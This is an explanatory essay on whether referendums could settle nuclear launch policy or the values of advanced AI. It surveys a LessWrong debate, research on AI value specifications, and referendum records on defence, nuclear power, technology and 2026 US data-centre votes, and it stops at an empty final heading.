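# Can referendums decide nuclear launch policy or the values of advanced AI?

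## What would be put to a vote

A referendum is a vote that a state holds to let its people decide, or advise on, a policy issue. Some writers on artificial intelligence want the public to settle the values of advanced AI systems by referendum, or at least by a procedure that gives every person equal weight. Critics answer that states do not let voters decide matters this serious, citing nuclear weapons as an example.

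Both positions appear in the comments under *Moral Alignment*, a post by Gordon Seidoh Worley on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Worley proposed that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings, including animals, and the commenters argued about whose wishes should count. Much of the thread concerns coherent extrapolated volition, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One commenter favoured giving each living human an equal vote in working out what people would want, because equal shares are an obvious point for rivals to settle on (a Schelling point, in game theory) and every added complication gives somebody a reason to race to build the system first. Another commenter thought equal shares too implausible to be worth discussing, and expected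 a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, to strike an ad hoc bargain. Someone replied that direct democracies exist, and that one person, one vote is already fairly close to how people govern themselves. In a further comment, someone argued that this may not last, because liberal government owes its success to the economic value of human labour, which is not guaranteed to continue.

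One sceptic said, "We don't run referendums on whether to fire nukes." Another person replied that the cases are very different. Under mutual assured destruction, where each nuclear power deters the others by being able to strike back, somebody must be able to order a launch faster than the world could vote, whereas choosing an AI's values carries far less built-in time pressure. Sceptics answered that no country votes on its policy for using nuclear weapons either, whether in a first strike or in retaliation. They argued that referendums on anything are rare because a handful of elites win votes or money and then do as they like, and that a leader whose values people dislike will tell them they should have voted for someone else.

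The word "vote" changed meaning during this exchange. In the earlier comments it meant a person's weight in a calculation that an AI would carry out, but in the nuclear comparison it means an actual ballot.

### Kinds of referendum

Referendums differ in how they start. Some constitutions require them for certain decisions, as Ireland's does for any constitutional amendment. Elsewhere a government or parliament chooses to hold one, as the United Kingdom's did in 2016 on leaving the European Union. In some countries, most famously Switzerland, citizens can force a vote by collecting a set number of signatures, which is called a citizens' initiative.

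Referendums also differ in their legal effect. A binding result obliges the authorities to act on it, while a consultative one leaves them legally free to ignore it, as the British Parliament was in 2016. A referendum that citizens force by collecting signatures can still be only advisory, as national ones were in the Netherlands between 2015 and 2018. Some laws set a turnout or approval threshold, a minimum share of the electorate that must take part, or vote yes, for the result to count. A company can also ballot its customers, but that is a user vote, and the company decides what force the result has.

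One sceptical commenter wrote that getting a referendum takes an unusual amount of coordinated rebellion against the current leader. That describes a citizens' initiative on a question the government would rather avoid, but not a vote that the constitution requires or that a leader calls for their own reasons. The remark about leaders who claim a mandate is a fair prediction of what they would say, but weaker evidence of what voters chose. In an election, people pick one candidate or party for every issue at once, so a voter who likes a candidate's tax plans but dislikes their AI policy cannot vote on that policy separately, as they could in a referendum.

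### Single decisions and standing rules

"Firing nukes" can refer to a launch order or to launch policy, which people in the thread only gradually distinguished. A launch order is the decision to fire nuclear weapons in a particular situation. Launch policy is the set of rules, fixed in advance, on who may give that order and in what circumstances. In the United States, the president may order a launch without anyone's consent, a rule known as sole authority. Launch policy also covers whether a country would ever resort to first use, which means using nuclear weapons before an opponent has done so.

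A leader may have only minutes to order a nuclear launch, which is too little time for a vote. Governments write launch policy in peacetime and keep it for years, so there is time to hold a referendum on it. If no country has held one, the reason must be something other than lack of time.

*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a political science article on whether nuclear weapons are compatible with democracy, describes nuclear-armed democracies as "restricted" because democratic processes cannot apply to one part of what the state does. The article does not treat such limits as unique to nuclear weapons, but says they matter because nuclear decisions may be among the most important a democracy makes. A question's importance has therefore not been enough to bring it under democratic control. A vote on launch policy may still be possible, since the absence of such votes may only mean that nobody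 with the power to call one has wanted to.

AI also involves both individual decisions and general policy. A chatbot in effect decides each time whether to answer a request or decline it, and nobody suggests voting on those decisions. The proposal is to vote on the general principles behind them, so launch policy is a closer comparison than a single launch decision. The commenter who stressed the difference in speed acknowledged that people might create time pressure themselves, for example through an arms race. The commenter added that if a race were so fast that someone had to choose an AI's values at the pace of a nuclear launch, human values would have almost no chance of surviving. That is a reason to avoid such a race, but not evidence that there will be time for a vote.

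The commenters also disagreed about which AI system the vote would concern. One held that developers already align their models by a process they will probably also use for the decisive one, so the discussion that matters is happening now and in public. Another disagreed, guessing that outsiders would hear of negotiations over control of the long-run future only once they were over. The stakes of a ballot depend on which system it covers. A developer can revise the principles of a present-day product with the next version, and voters could revisit them too. But several commenters had in mind a single system that would permanently shape the future, so a mistake in the vote might be impossible to correct.

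### What a specification is

A vote on AI values would have to produce, amend or approve a specification, which is a written statement of the principles an AI system should follow and how it should rank them when they conflict. The developer, the company that trains the system, writes the specification. OpenAI calls its version a model spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution.

In *Decoding Alignment*, the computer scientist Ilias Chalkidis (2025) breaks value specification into several questions: which objectives the developer selects, who defines them and by what process, how the developer makes them usable in training, and which objective takes priority when two conflict. He looked for answers in the published documentation of six families of language models from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. All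 the developers based their account of alignment on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. It was often unclear who had the authority to choose these objectives, and developers seemed to have chosen them on their companies' behalf with little or no reflection. They rarely explained how to rank the objectives. Chalkidis worked from articles, technical reports and the summary documents released with new models. He last updated the survey in September 2025, so newer specifications may answer more of his questions.

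For a referendum, the lack of a ranking among the values matters more than the lack of an author. Hardly anyone would vote against helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, so a large majority in favour of all three would settle very little. People start to disagree when a truthful and helpful answer could also help someone do harm, and voters would need to say which consideration should give way. Chalkidis also warns that writers often use the word "values" to present narrow, service-oriented objectives as universal human values. Much of a specification may resemble a code of conduct for a customer-facing business, and a national electorate may not need to be consulted on that part.

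A model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, and the developer then trains it to act on the objectives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces much of that human labour by having a model generate answers that follow written principles. The developer then trains on the contrast between these answers and ones generated without the principles.

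### Choosing values and getting a system to follow them

*AI Moral Alignment*, another LessWrong post, quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that once technical alignment is solved, the question of whose values to align the system to "may turn out to be an even harder problem". Steingrüber and Baum (2025) draw the same distinction more precisely in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. The technical problem is to find algorithms that make a system's behaviour respect a set of constraints, and the normative problem is to determine what those constraints should be.

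People often confuse choosing an AI system's values with putting those values into the system. Some philosophers, for example, examined human feedback, constitutional AI and the crowdsourcing of moral judgements, and concluded that none of these is a democratic procedure. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are ways of putting values into a system after somebody has chosen them, not procedures for choosing them. The list of principles in constitutional AI could come from moral philosophers or from everyone the system affects, and the training would run the same way. A referendum affects only the choice of values. Even if 90% of voters approved a principle, the developer would still have to get the model to follow it, and the model could still break it.

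The normative problem involves more than listing moral rules. According to Steingrüber and Baum, somebody has to identify the relevant reasons in each situation, measure how strong each one is, and combine them into an overall verdict. The reasons include legal and social ones. For example, taking discarded food from a supermarket's bin may be morally acceptable but illegal, and people disagree about which consideration should prevail. Voters could in principle take on some or all of these steps. Steingrüber and Baum describe mixed arrangements in which, for instance, the public supplies the reasons and experts add missing ones or veto others.

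Steingrüber and Baum trace the case for asking voters rather than ethics experts to moral disagreement. Reasonable people differ about what is right, and about whether there is a single right answer, so nobody can justify an AI's constraints by proving them correct. Advocates of democratic approaches try to justify the constraints politically instead, arguing that they are legitimate because the people who live under them had a say. This favours voters over experts only if four things are true: an AI's alignment can coerce its users; that coercion is illegitimate unless something justifies it; a democratic procedure can justify it; and experts cannot avoid the problem by other means. Steingrüber and Baum consider this argument more promising than complaints about the authority of experts, but not secure.

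Another argument is that large electorates get better answers. It rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, which supposes that each voter chooses between a correct and an incorrect option and picks the correct one with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With *p* at 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. With *p* at 0.45, the majority in a large electorate is almost certainly wrong. Real voters influence one another, and although weaker versions of the theorem allow for some of this, anyone relying on them would have to show that their conditions hold for a vote on AI. Steingrüber and Baum add two objections: experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit, and the theorem assumes that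 a correct answer exists, which is hard to reconcile with a case for democracy that starts from doubt about whether one does. They conclude that neither experts nor a democratic procedure may be enough alone, and they favour combining the two, with safeguards against any one party monopolising AI.

### What a feasible vote requires

A vote on AI values could be legitimate in theory but never be held, or be held and have no effect. A feasible vote has to meet five requirements, and the two nuclear cases differ in which ones they fail.

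1. Someone can call the vote. Either the law demands it, or a government wants it, or citizens have a procedure for forcing it. This is where the sceptical commenters expected a vote on launch policy or on AI values to fail.
2. The vote fits the time available. A launch order fails here whatever else is true of it. Launch policy passes, and AI values pass only if developers are not moving so fast that the choice is over before the campaign ends.
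3. Someone can write the question. Most ballots offer two options, whereas a specification contains many principles and an order among them. The organisers also have to decide who may vote, which is awkward for a system with users in many countries.
4. Voters can judge what they are deciding. They need enough grasp of the options to tell which one they prefer, and what it would mean in practice.
5. The result binds. The government must have a duty to act on it and the power to impose it on the developer, which may be a company in another country. The developer must then be able to train a system that does what the voters chose, and on that last step the referendum has no influence.

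## How often voters have decided questions of war, defence and nuclear weapons

The Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau, a research institute at the University of Zurich, has a database of more than 3,000 national referendums since 1791. *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026), the centre's latest annual overview, counts 30 in 2025, compared with an average of 42.3 a year over the previous ten years. The sceptics on LessWrong who called referendums rare did not count them.

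The database counts every question separately, and governments often put several to voters on the same day, so those 42.3 votes a year took place on only about 18 days. If those days were spread evenly over the roughly 200 countries and territories in the database, each would have one voting day every eleven years.

Referendums are very unevenly distributed across countries. In *The World of Referendums*, Brüggemann, Gut and colleagues (2023) counted 3,072 votes since 1790, 795 of them in Switzerland and Liechtenstein. Ten countries account for half of all referendums since 1900. Silagadze and Gherghina note in *Referendum Policies across Political Systems* that the four most populous countries, China, India, Indonesia and the United States, hold no national referendums. A national vote on any subject would therefore be a novelty in these countries. Three of the four have nuclear weapons,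 and the United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers.

Referendums have become more common over the long run. Brüggemann and colleagues found around 50 in the first decade of the twentieth century, more than 600 in the 1990s and a little over 400 in the 2010s. In Swissinfo's *Swiss report sheds light on state of direct democracy worldwide*, Labud says countries now hold about three times as many as they did 70 years ago, and she expects the number to stay about the same.

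### What the votes are about

Brüggemann and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of referendums outside Switzerland and Liechtenstein dealt with state organisation, such as constitutions and electoral rules. Liberal democracies were almost the only countries to vote regularly on policies. A referendum on launch policy or AI values would therefore be of a less common kind, even without considering how sensitive the subject is.

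Swiss voters decide a much wider range of questions. The Swiss edition of *The World of Referendums* (Ezzaini, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2024) lists security policy among the less frequent topics of votes in the cantons, the states that make up the Swiss federation. Public finance, social policy and state organisation come up far more often. Defence is mainly a federal matter, though, so the cantons have little reason to vote on it.

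The most detailed classification for the rest of Europe comes from Silagadze and Gherghina (2019), in *Bringing the policy in*. They collected 630 national referendums held between 1793 and 2019 and sorted them into 12 policy areas:

- the constitution
- state formation, such as independence
- the political and electoral system
- interior policy
- foreign affairs
- the economy
- the environment
- health
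- education
- family, ethics and moral issues
- labour and social policy
- the media

The political and electoral system accounts for almost a third of the votes and interior policy for almost 17%. Education, health and the media together make up only about 5%.

Silagadze and Gherghina have no separate category for defence. They place votes on joining NATO, such as Georgia's in 2008, under foreign affairs, along with Lithuania's 1992 vote on the withdrawal of Soviet troops. They place votes on nuclear power plants under the environment. In their companion study, they classify Austria's 2013 vote on conscription as interior policy. They assign each vote only to its main policy area, so counting those on defence means going through the individual questions. More than 30 of the 630 votes, about one in twenty, dealt with European integration or NATO, but that figure is of little help because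 it combines votes on a military alliance with votes on matters such as adopting the euro.

Two features of the dataset make defence votes look scarcer than they are. Silagadze and Gherghina left out Switzerland, which has voted on nuclear weapons, because its roughly 600 votes would have dominated the data. They also count each question as a separate referendum, so Azerbaijan's 2016 constitutional vote counts as 27 referendums, while a single-question vote about an alliance counts as one.

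### The votes of 2025

A single year is small enough to check by hand. Labud and colleagues describe all 30 questions that voters faced in 2025.

| Place | Questions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 7 | Constitutional amendments, including citizenship rules, an anti-corruption ombudsman and electoral districts |
| Italy | 5 | Employment law (four questions); access to citizenship |
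| Switzerland | 5 | Environmental limits on the economy; tax on owner-occupied homes; electronic identity; compulsory service; inheritance tax |
| Ecuador | 4 | Foreign military bases; size of parliament; state funding of parties; electing an assembly to write a new constitution |
| Cayman Islands | 3 | Cruise port; national lottery; cannabis |
| Slovenia | 2 | Pension supplements for artists; assisted suicide |
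| Guinea | 1 | New constitution |
| Hungary | 1 | Ukraine's accession to the European Union |
| Nauru | 1 | Length of the parliamentary term |
| Taiwan | 1 | Reopening a nuclear power plant |

Two of the 30 concerned defence (foreign bases in Ecuador and compulsory service in Switzerland), and another two concerned technology (the Taiwanese power plant and the Swiss electronic identity). Defence therefore accounted for 7% of the total, and the two subjects together for 13%. Defence looks a little more common when measured by voting days, since it came up on two of the year's 13.

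Ecuador's 2008 constitution forbids foreign military bases and any foreign installation with a military purpose. President Daniel Noboa's government wanted to lift the ban. The United States wanted to return, and its Secretary of Homeland Security had toured the country with a renewed military presence in mind. In a referendum on 16 November 2025, with a turnout of 80%, 60% of voters rejected lifting the ban.

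President Noboa asked for more freedom in military policy, with the backing of a much stronger country, and voters refused. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that elites win office and then do as they like. Voters also rejected the other three proposals on the ballot, so some may have been voting against Noboa. But the proposal to shrink parliament got 46.3% of the vote, about six points more than the one on military bases, which suggests that many people considered the bases separately.

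The Swiss question is less clearly about defence. Swiss men already have to do military service, and the initiative would have given citizens in general a duty to serve. Its supporters wanted the country to be better prepared for emergencies and to have a stronger sense of shared civic duty, so the army was only part of their concern. More than 80% of voters rejected it. Someone who counted only questions about armed forces or bases might leave it out, and would then find only one defence vote that year.

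Hungary's consultation, known as Voks 2025, is harder to classify. It was about Ukraine's accession to the European Union, which is ordinarily a matter of foreign affairs, but Viktor Orbán's government presented accession as a threat to Hungary's security as well as its economy. The consultation had no legal basis, and nobody outside the government could verify the reported result of 95% against accession. The year's total is three security votes in 30 (10%) if it is included, or two in 29 (7%) if it is left out as unofficial. With numbers this small, one extra question in another year would move the share by several points.

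### Switzerland's votes on nuclear weapons

Swiss voters have twice decided questions about nuclear weapons, while their government was seriously considering acquiring them. Bolliger (2010), in *Die Mehrheit in der Deutschschweiz verhindert ein Atomwaffenverbot*, traces the first vote to 1957, when an official study commission favoured preparing to buy nuclear weapons. In July 1958 the Bundesrat, Switzerland's federal government, issued a statement that many people read as a decision to arm. A month later it explained that it had only decided to keep studying the question.

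By then peace campaigners, some of them prominent Social Democrats, had founded a movement against nuclear armament. They collected enough signatures to force a vote on a constitutional ban. It would have prohibited making, importing, storing or using nuclear weapons in Switzerland, or moving them through the country.

The campaigners called nuclear defence collective suicide. They argued that a small country with the bomb would deter nobody and would become a target, and that neutral Switzerland, the birthplace of the Red Cross, should not seek such weapons. Their opponents thought a ban premature because they expected that there would soon be small, "clean" bombs that a purely defensive army could use with a good conscience. The Bundesrat saw no obstacle to nuclear weapons in international law, ethics or neutrality, and it did not think a nuclear war would endanger the Swiss population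 much more than a conventional one.

On 1 April 1962, 34.8% voted for the ban, on a turnout of 55.6%. The French-speaking cantons of Neuchâtel, Vaud and Geneva voted yes with between 60% and 71%, and Italian-speaking Ticino with 53%. Every German-speaking canton voted no, and support was well below 20% in parts of central Switzerland.

The second vote was on an initiative that would have allowed Switzerland to acquire nuclear weapons, but only after a compulsory referendum. According to Bolliger (2010), *Das Volk überlässt den Entscheid über die atomare Bewaffnung dem Parlament*, the Social Democratic leadership offered this milder proposal to hold the party together after the ban had divided it. The party argued that letting citizens vote on secondary matters but not on something so fundamental would betray the idea of democracy. It added that politicians too often followed the army command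 and its experts uncritically on military questions.

In a report to parliament, the Bundesrat (1962) objected to a compulsory vote on buying nuclear weapons. A law of 1907 gave parliament the final say on the army's weapons, and the government saw no reason to treat nuclear ones differently. It argued that a compulsory vote would cause delay, possibly with fatal results, even if nobody opposed the purchase. It also argued that questions of armament were highly technical and changed quickly, and that scientists and manufacturers would hesitate to begin expensive development work if voters might later reject the product.

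The Bundesrat also objected to the initiative's wording, which covered nuclear weapons "of any kind" and might in theory include a tank or an aircraft with a nuclear engine. The wording also left unclear whether voters would decide once, on the principle, or again before each purchase. Opponents in the campaign added that the authorities could not fully inform the public without giving away military secrets, and asked voters to trust their politicians.

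The complaint about wording was sound, and a more careful draft could have met it. The argument about speed is weaker, because buying a new class of weapon takes years and a vote can take place in that time. The Swiss process was slow, however. The Social Democrats submitted their signatures in July 1959, and the vote took place nearly four years later, on 26 May 1963, partly because the authorities waited for the result of the vote on the ban.

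The proposal to give Swiss voters the right to decide on nuclear arms won 37.8% of the vote on a turnout of 48.8%. Many people seem to have voted on the bomb itself, as they had the year before, rather than on who should decide. Support was only three points higher than in 1962, and the same four cantons voted yes, joined by the city canton of Basel-Stadt. Both camps had argued about the bomb as well as about procedure, and opponents accused the initiative's supporters of still wanting to keep Switzerland from arming. Some voters, however, probably did prefer to leave the decision to parliament.

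Most Swiss citizens' initiatives fail, whatever their topic. They need a majority of both voters and cantons to pass, and Ezzaini and colleagues found that only about one in ten has done so at national level since 1970. They also found that, in all national votes since 1870, voters accepted 44.2% of proposals on security policy. This is within the range for other topics, from 38.5% for the environment to 53.3% for agriculture and for foreign policy. The kind of referendum affected the chance of success more than the subject did. The two defeats are therefore poor evidence that voters shy away from military questions.

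The 1962 vote left open the option of Switzerland acquiring nuclear weapons, and the 1963 vote left that decision with parliament. Switzerland never built or bought a nuclear weapon, and it formally ended its programme in 1988.

Swiss voters have continued to decide military questions. In 1972 they narrowly rejected a ban on arms exports. In December 2001 they rejected an initiative for a Switzerland without an army (Bundesrat, 2002) and, on the same day, another for a civilian peace service. Eighteen months later they approved, by about three to one, an army reform that parliament had already passed (Bundesrat, *Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung*, 2003).

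### Votes on war itself

Voters have had less say over going to war than over weapons or bases, but they have had a say in ending a war. A week after the Swiss rejected the nuclear ban in 1962, a large majority in France approved the Evian Accords, which ended the Algerian War. Silagadze and Gherghina classify that vote under foreign affairs. The French government had negotiated the terms before it called the vote, so voters could only accept or reject them, and nothing on the battlefield depended on how quickly they decided.

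In the 1930s Louis Ludlow, a Democratic congressman from Indiana, proposed amending the US Constitution so that a declaration of war by Congress would take effect only if a majority approved it in a national referendum. The rule would not have applied if an enemy had invaded or attacked the country. In January 1938 the House of Representatives voted by 209 to 188 against debating the proposal. The 188 votes for debate were also far short of the two-thirds majority needed to pass a constitutional amendment.

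Ludlow's supporters argued that the people who would fight a war and pay for it should decide whether it was worth it. Many Americans had come to regret entering the First World War and blamed bankers and arms manufacturers for drawing the country in. President Franklin Roosevelt replied that the amendment would cripple any president in conducting foreign policy and encourage other countries to think they could violate American rights with impunity.

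Roosevelt's objection is about what foreign governments would expect, and it holds even if there is plenty of time to vote. A threat to fight is less effective if the other side doubts that the public will approve. The same objection applies to requiring a referendum before any first use of nuclear weapons, since the threat of first use is meant to deter an opponent in advance. It applies less to a referendum that sets launch policy in peacetime, because an opponent would then know the rule instead of guessing how a future vote might go. Voters could still weaken deterrence by choosing a restrictive rule.

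Ludlow exempted attacks on the United States from his proposed referendum, conceding that some decisions cannot wait for a ballot. He wanted a vote on wars that the country would choose to enter, when Congress would normally have time to debate. This is close to the distinction between ordering a launch under attack and adopting a launch policy beforehand.

### What "rare" means here

If the share in 2025 was typical, voters somewhere in the world decide about three national questions on defence each year. This estimate is rough because it rests on two votes from one year, and one of those was only partly about defence. In most countries, a citizen could easily live a whole life without voting on such a question.

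Referendums on defence are rare largely because most countries seldom hold referendums at all, and those they do hold are usually about the constitution or the political system. European voters have seldom been asked about education either, yet few people would conclude that they are unfit to decide how schools should work. An organiser can expect little precedent and, in many countries, no established procedure, but the rarity of these votes does not show that one would fail.

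The sceptics have a stronger case on the use of nuclear weapons. The Swiss and Ecuadorian votes are useful precedents for a vote on launch policy because they were about standing rules on military power, but none of them decided when a nuclear-armed government could fire its nuclear weapons.

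## How often voters have decided questions of technology

Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) discussed a proposed California vote on AI chatbots in their commentary *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*. They wrote that "very few if any" exercises in direct democracy had dealt with powerful technologies such as electricity, the personal computer, nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. If they are right, someone organising a vote on AI values has almost no earlier votes to learn from.

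The claim is fair for the personal computer, which no electorate seems to have voted on. It is weaker for electricity, because in 1930, for instance, voters in Washington State approved a law letting local communities set up publicly owned power utilities. The claim is wrong for nuclear energy, and the Swiss votes of 1962 and 1963 are exceptions to it for nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear power

Voters in eight places have decided at least 22 national questions about nuclear power. The Swiss decided three of these in 1979 and 1984, and Sweden held a vote with three options in 1980. The other 18 came up in these votes:

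| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Start up the finished Zwentendorf plant | 64% | 50.5% no | The plant never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power |
| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three legal provisions that supported nuclear power | 65% | Between 72% and 81% yes | Italy closed its last plants by 1990 |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power; build no new plants for ten years | 40% | Phase-out: 53% no. Ten-year pause: 54.5% yes | Existing plants kept running |
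| Switzerland, May 2003 | Phase out nuclear power; extend the pause | 50% | Phase-out: 66% no. Longer pause: 58% no | New plants became legally possible again |
| Lithuania, October 2008 | Keep the Ignalina plant running | 48% | About 90% yes, but turnout was too low | The plant closed at the end of 2009, as Lithuania had promised the European Union |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the law allowing new plants | 55% | 94% yes | The government dropped its building plans |
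| Lithuania, October 2012 | Build a new plant (consultative) | 53% | 65% no | A new government shelved the project |
| Bulgaria, January 2013 | Build a new plant | 20% | 61% yes, but turnout was too low | Parliament abandoned the project |
| Switzerland, November 2016 | Close each plant after 45 years at most | 45% | 54% no | Plants kept running without a fixed closing date |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | Energy law ending permits for new plants | 43% | 58% yes | The law took effect in 2018 |
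| Taiwan, November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for closing all plants | 55% | 59% yes | The deadline went, but plants closed as their licences expired |
| Taiwan, December 2021 | Start up the unfinished Lungmen plant | 41% | 53% no | The plant stayed unused |
| Kazakhstan, October 2024 | Build a nuclear plant | 64% | 71% yes | The government chose Russia's Rosatom to lead construction |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Reopen the Maanshan plant | 30% | 74% yes, but too few yes votes | The plant stayed shut while its owner studied a restart |

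Twenty-two questions are less than 1% of the roughly 3,000 national referendums on record. Most of the thirty or so countries that run nuclear power plants, including the United States, France and China, have never held a national vote on nuclear power. Votes on nuclear power, like votes on defence, are therefore rare. But Klaus and colleagues overlooked examples even in their own state. In 1976 Californians voted by about two to one against an initiative to restrict nuclear plants, and in 1989 voters in the Sacramento area closed a plant run by their public utility.

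Voters have not consistently taken one side on nuclear power. The Swiss repeatedly refused to shut working plants but agreed to stop building new ones. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and again in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, so they may have been reacting to the latest disaster. Neither vote settled the matter, since one Italian government passed a law for new plants in 2009 and another approved a bill to bring nuclear power back in 2025. Kazakhstan's result deserves more caution than the others because the government wanted the plant and gave its opponents little room to campaign.

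### Austria's finished power plant

Austria began building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube north-west of Vienna, in 1972. By 1978 the plant was ready to run, but protests against it had grown. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats had a majority in parliament and could have opened it on their own. The conservative People's Party would not share responsibility for the decision, though much of the party favoured nuclear power. In June 1978 parliament passed a law to start the plant, subject to approval in a binding referendum.

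On 5 November, 50.5% voted no. Fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million separated the two sides.

Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote against a plant they might otherwise have accepted. The margin was so small that these voters could have decided the result. He stayed in office, and six months later his party won its largest share of the vote ever.

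In December 1978 parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate power. Supporters of the plant spent years trying to reverse the decision, and the owners gave up only in 1985, after another attempt in parliament failed. In 1999 parliament put the ban into a constitutional law that also banned nuclear weapons.

Austria is the clearest case of voters stopping a technology that was ready to use. The government wanted to open the nuclear plant and had the votes in parliament to do it, and the money had already been spent, yet it obeyed a vote of 50.5% against. The result was also unusually easy to enforce because it concerned one domestic plant owned by public utilities.

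### Taiwan's majority that fell short

In Taiwan, a large majority vote did not keep nuclear plants open. The governing Democratic Progressive Party, which opposed nuclear power, had written into law in 2017 that all nuclear plants must close by 2025. In November 2018, 59% voted to repeal that deadline. The government removed it from the law but still let the plants close one after another as their licences ran out. Labud and colleagues mistakenly describe the 2018 vote as confirming the phase-out.

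The last reactor, at Maanshan, shut down in May 2025. Opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, called a referendum for 23 August on whether the plant should reopen if the authorities confirmed it was safe. Labud and colleagues report 4,341,432 votes in favour and 1,511,693 against. But the law also required yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, or about 5 million people, and the proposal fell roughly 660,000 short.

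Turnout was just under 30%. With the same split between yes and no, a turnout of about 34% would have been enough. In 2018, when the referendum took place on the same day as local elections, turnout was 55%. The choice of date may therefore have mattered as much as the balance of opinion.

Taiwan's rule counts only yes votes, so an opponent gains nothing by staying at home. Under a minimum-turnout rule, a no vote can help the proposal reach the minimum. Labud and colleagues note that this gives opponents in Italy a reason to abstain. The Italian government urged citizens not to take part in the five votes of 2025, all of which failed because turnout was too low. Lithuania's vote in 2008 and Bulgaria's in 2013 also failed under minimum-turnout rules.

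The Taiwanese vote left the Maanshan nuclear plant closed but did not settle whether it would reopen. President Lai Ching-te said he respected the result but did not rule out nuclear power in future, and the state-owned power company went on to study whether the plant could restart.

### Genetic engineering and electronic identity

Swiss voters have also decided on technologies that aren't tied to a single site. In June 1998 they rejected, by two to one, an initiative to ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Drug companies and scientists had warned that the initiative would damage medical research. In November 2005, 55.7% of voters and every canton approved a much narrower initiative, a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Parliament has extended that ban several times.

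The 2005 initiative did not restrict laboratories and had an end date, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Opinion may also have shifted in the seven years between the votes. In both cases voters decided only whether to prohibit certain uses of the technology, while parliament and the government set the rules for research.

The votes on electronic identity came closer to deciding how a system should work. In March 2021, 64% of Swiss voters rejected a law under which private companies would have issued digital identities recognised by the state. According to Labud and colleagues, critics worried about privacy, democratic accountability and leaving a public task to companies. The government then designed a scheme that the state would mostly run, and about 50.4% accepted it in September 2025, the closest result of any national referendum in the world that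 year.

The defeat in 2021 led the government to change who would run the system, so voters influenced its design. But they could only accept or reject a complete law, and the government could not tell from a no vote which alternative would pass. Voters approved a new version four and a half years later, by about 21,000 votes.

### Data centres in the United States

In 2026 many American communities voted on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems. Port Washington, a suburb of Milwaukee, voted by about two to one in April to restrict future projects (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Voters around the country decided six local measures before November and chose limits every time.

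On 3 November, voters in ten states decided another 41 measures on data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, published by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, counted 40 results in favour of limits. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them. The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 were non-binding.

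Ohio had 21 of the measures, more than any other state. According to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*, 11 were bans, which passed with about 73% of the vote on average. Most applied only to centres above a certain electricity demand, usually 25 megawatts. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) gives unofficial results for each measure. The closest was in Sprigg, a rural township, where 53% approved a zoning review for large developments. In Grove City, 54.6% voted to require a citywide vote on each future development, including data centres, that covers at least 50 acres or uses very large amounts of power or water.

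The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Voters there rejected, by 325 to 105, a proposal to require an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved large projects (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The proposal would not have affected the data centre already under way. The mayor, who opposed the proposal, said the result was not simply a verdict on data centres.

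### Why the counts differ

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reported at least 33 restrictive results out of 41, citing a tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cited the same tracker but gave a total of 45 measures. By early the next morning, 33 restrictions had passed, six more were on course to pass, and five places had published no figures. The figure of 33 was therefore probably an incomplete count and does not mean that the other eight communities sided with the data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) later reported that all 41 counts were complete and 40 favoured new limits, which matches Bonatesta's result.

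Totals also depend on what people count. Wilmington, Ohio, voted separately on the zoning of four pieces of land, so Ohio had 21 measures but only 18 communities voting. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* gives a national total of 47, which matches the 41 measures of 3 November plus the six earlier ones. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorts results by which side benefited, so the rejection of a measure that favoured data centres counts as a vote for restriction. Counting only the restrictions that passed would give a much lower figure.

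Four more local measures were due in December. Two were in Clarksville, Arkansas, where residents had collected 425 signatures against each of two city ordinances (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The ordinances authorised the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre. Voters upheld the financing on 1 December (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote concerned only the financing, and construction had already begun. Of the year's 49 results to that point, 46 favoured limits. Hollis, Maine, was to vote on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, on 15 December on banning data centres that use 25 megawatts or more.

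### What the data-centre votes changed

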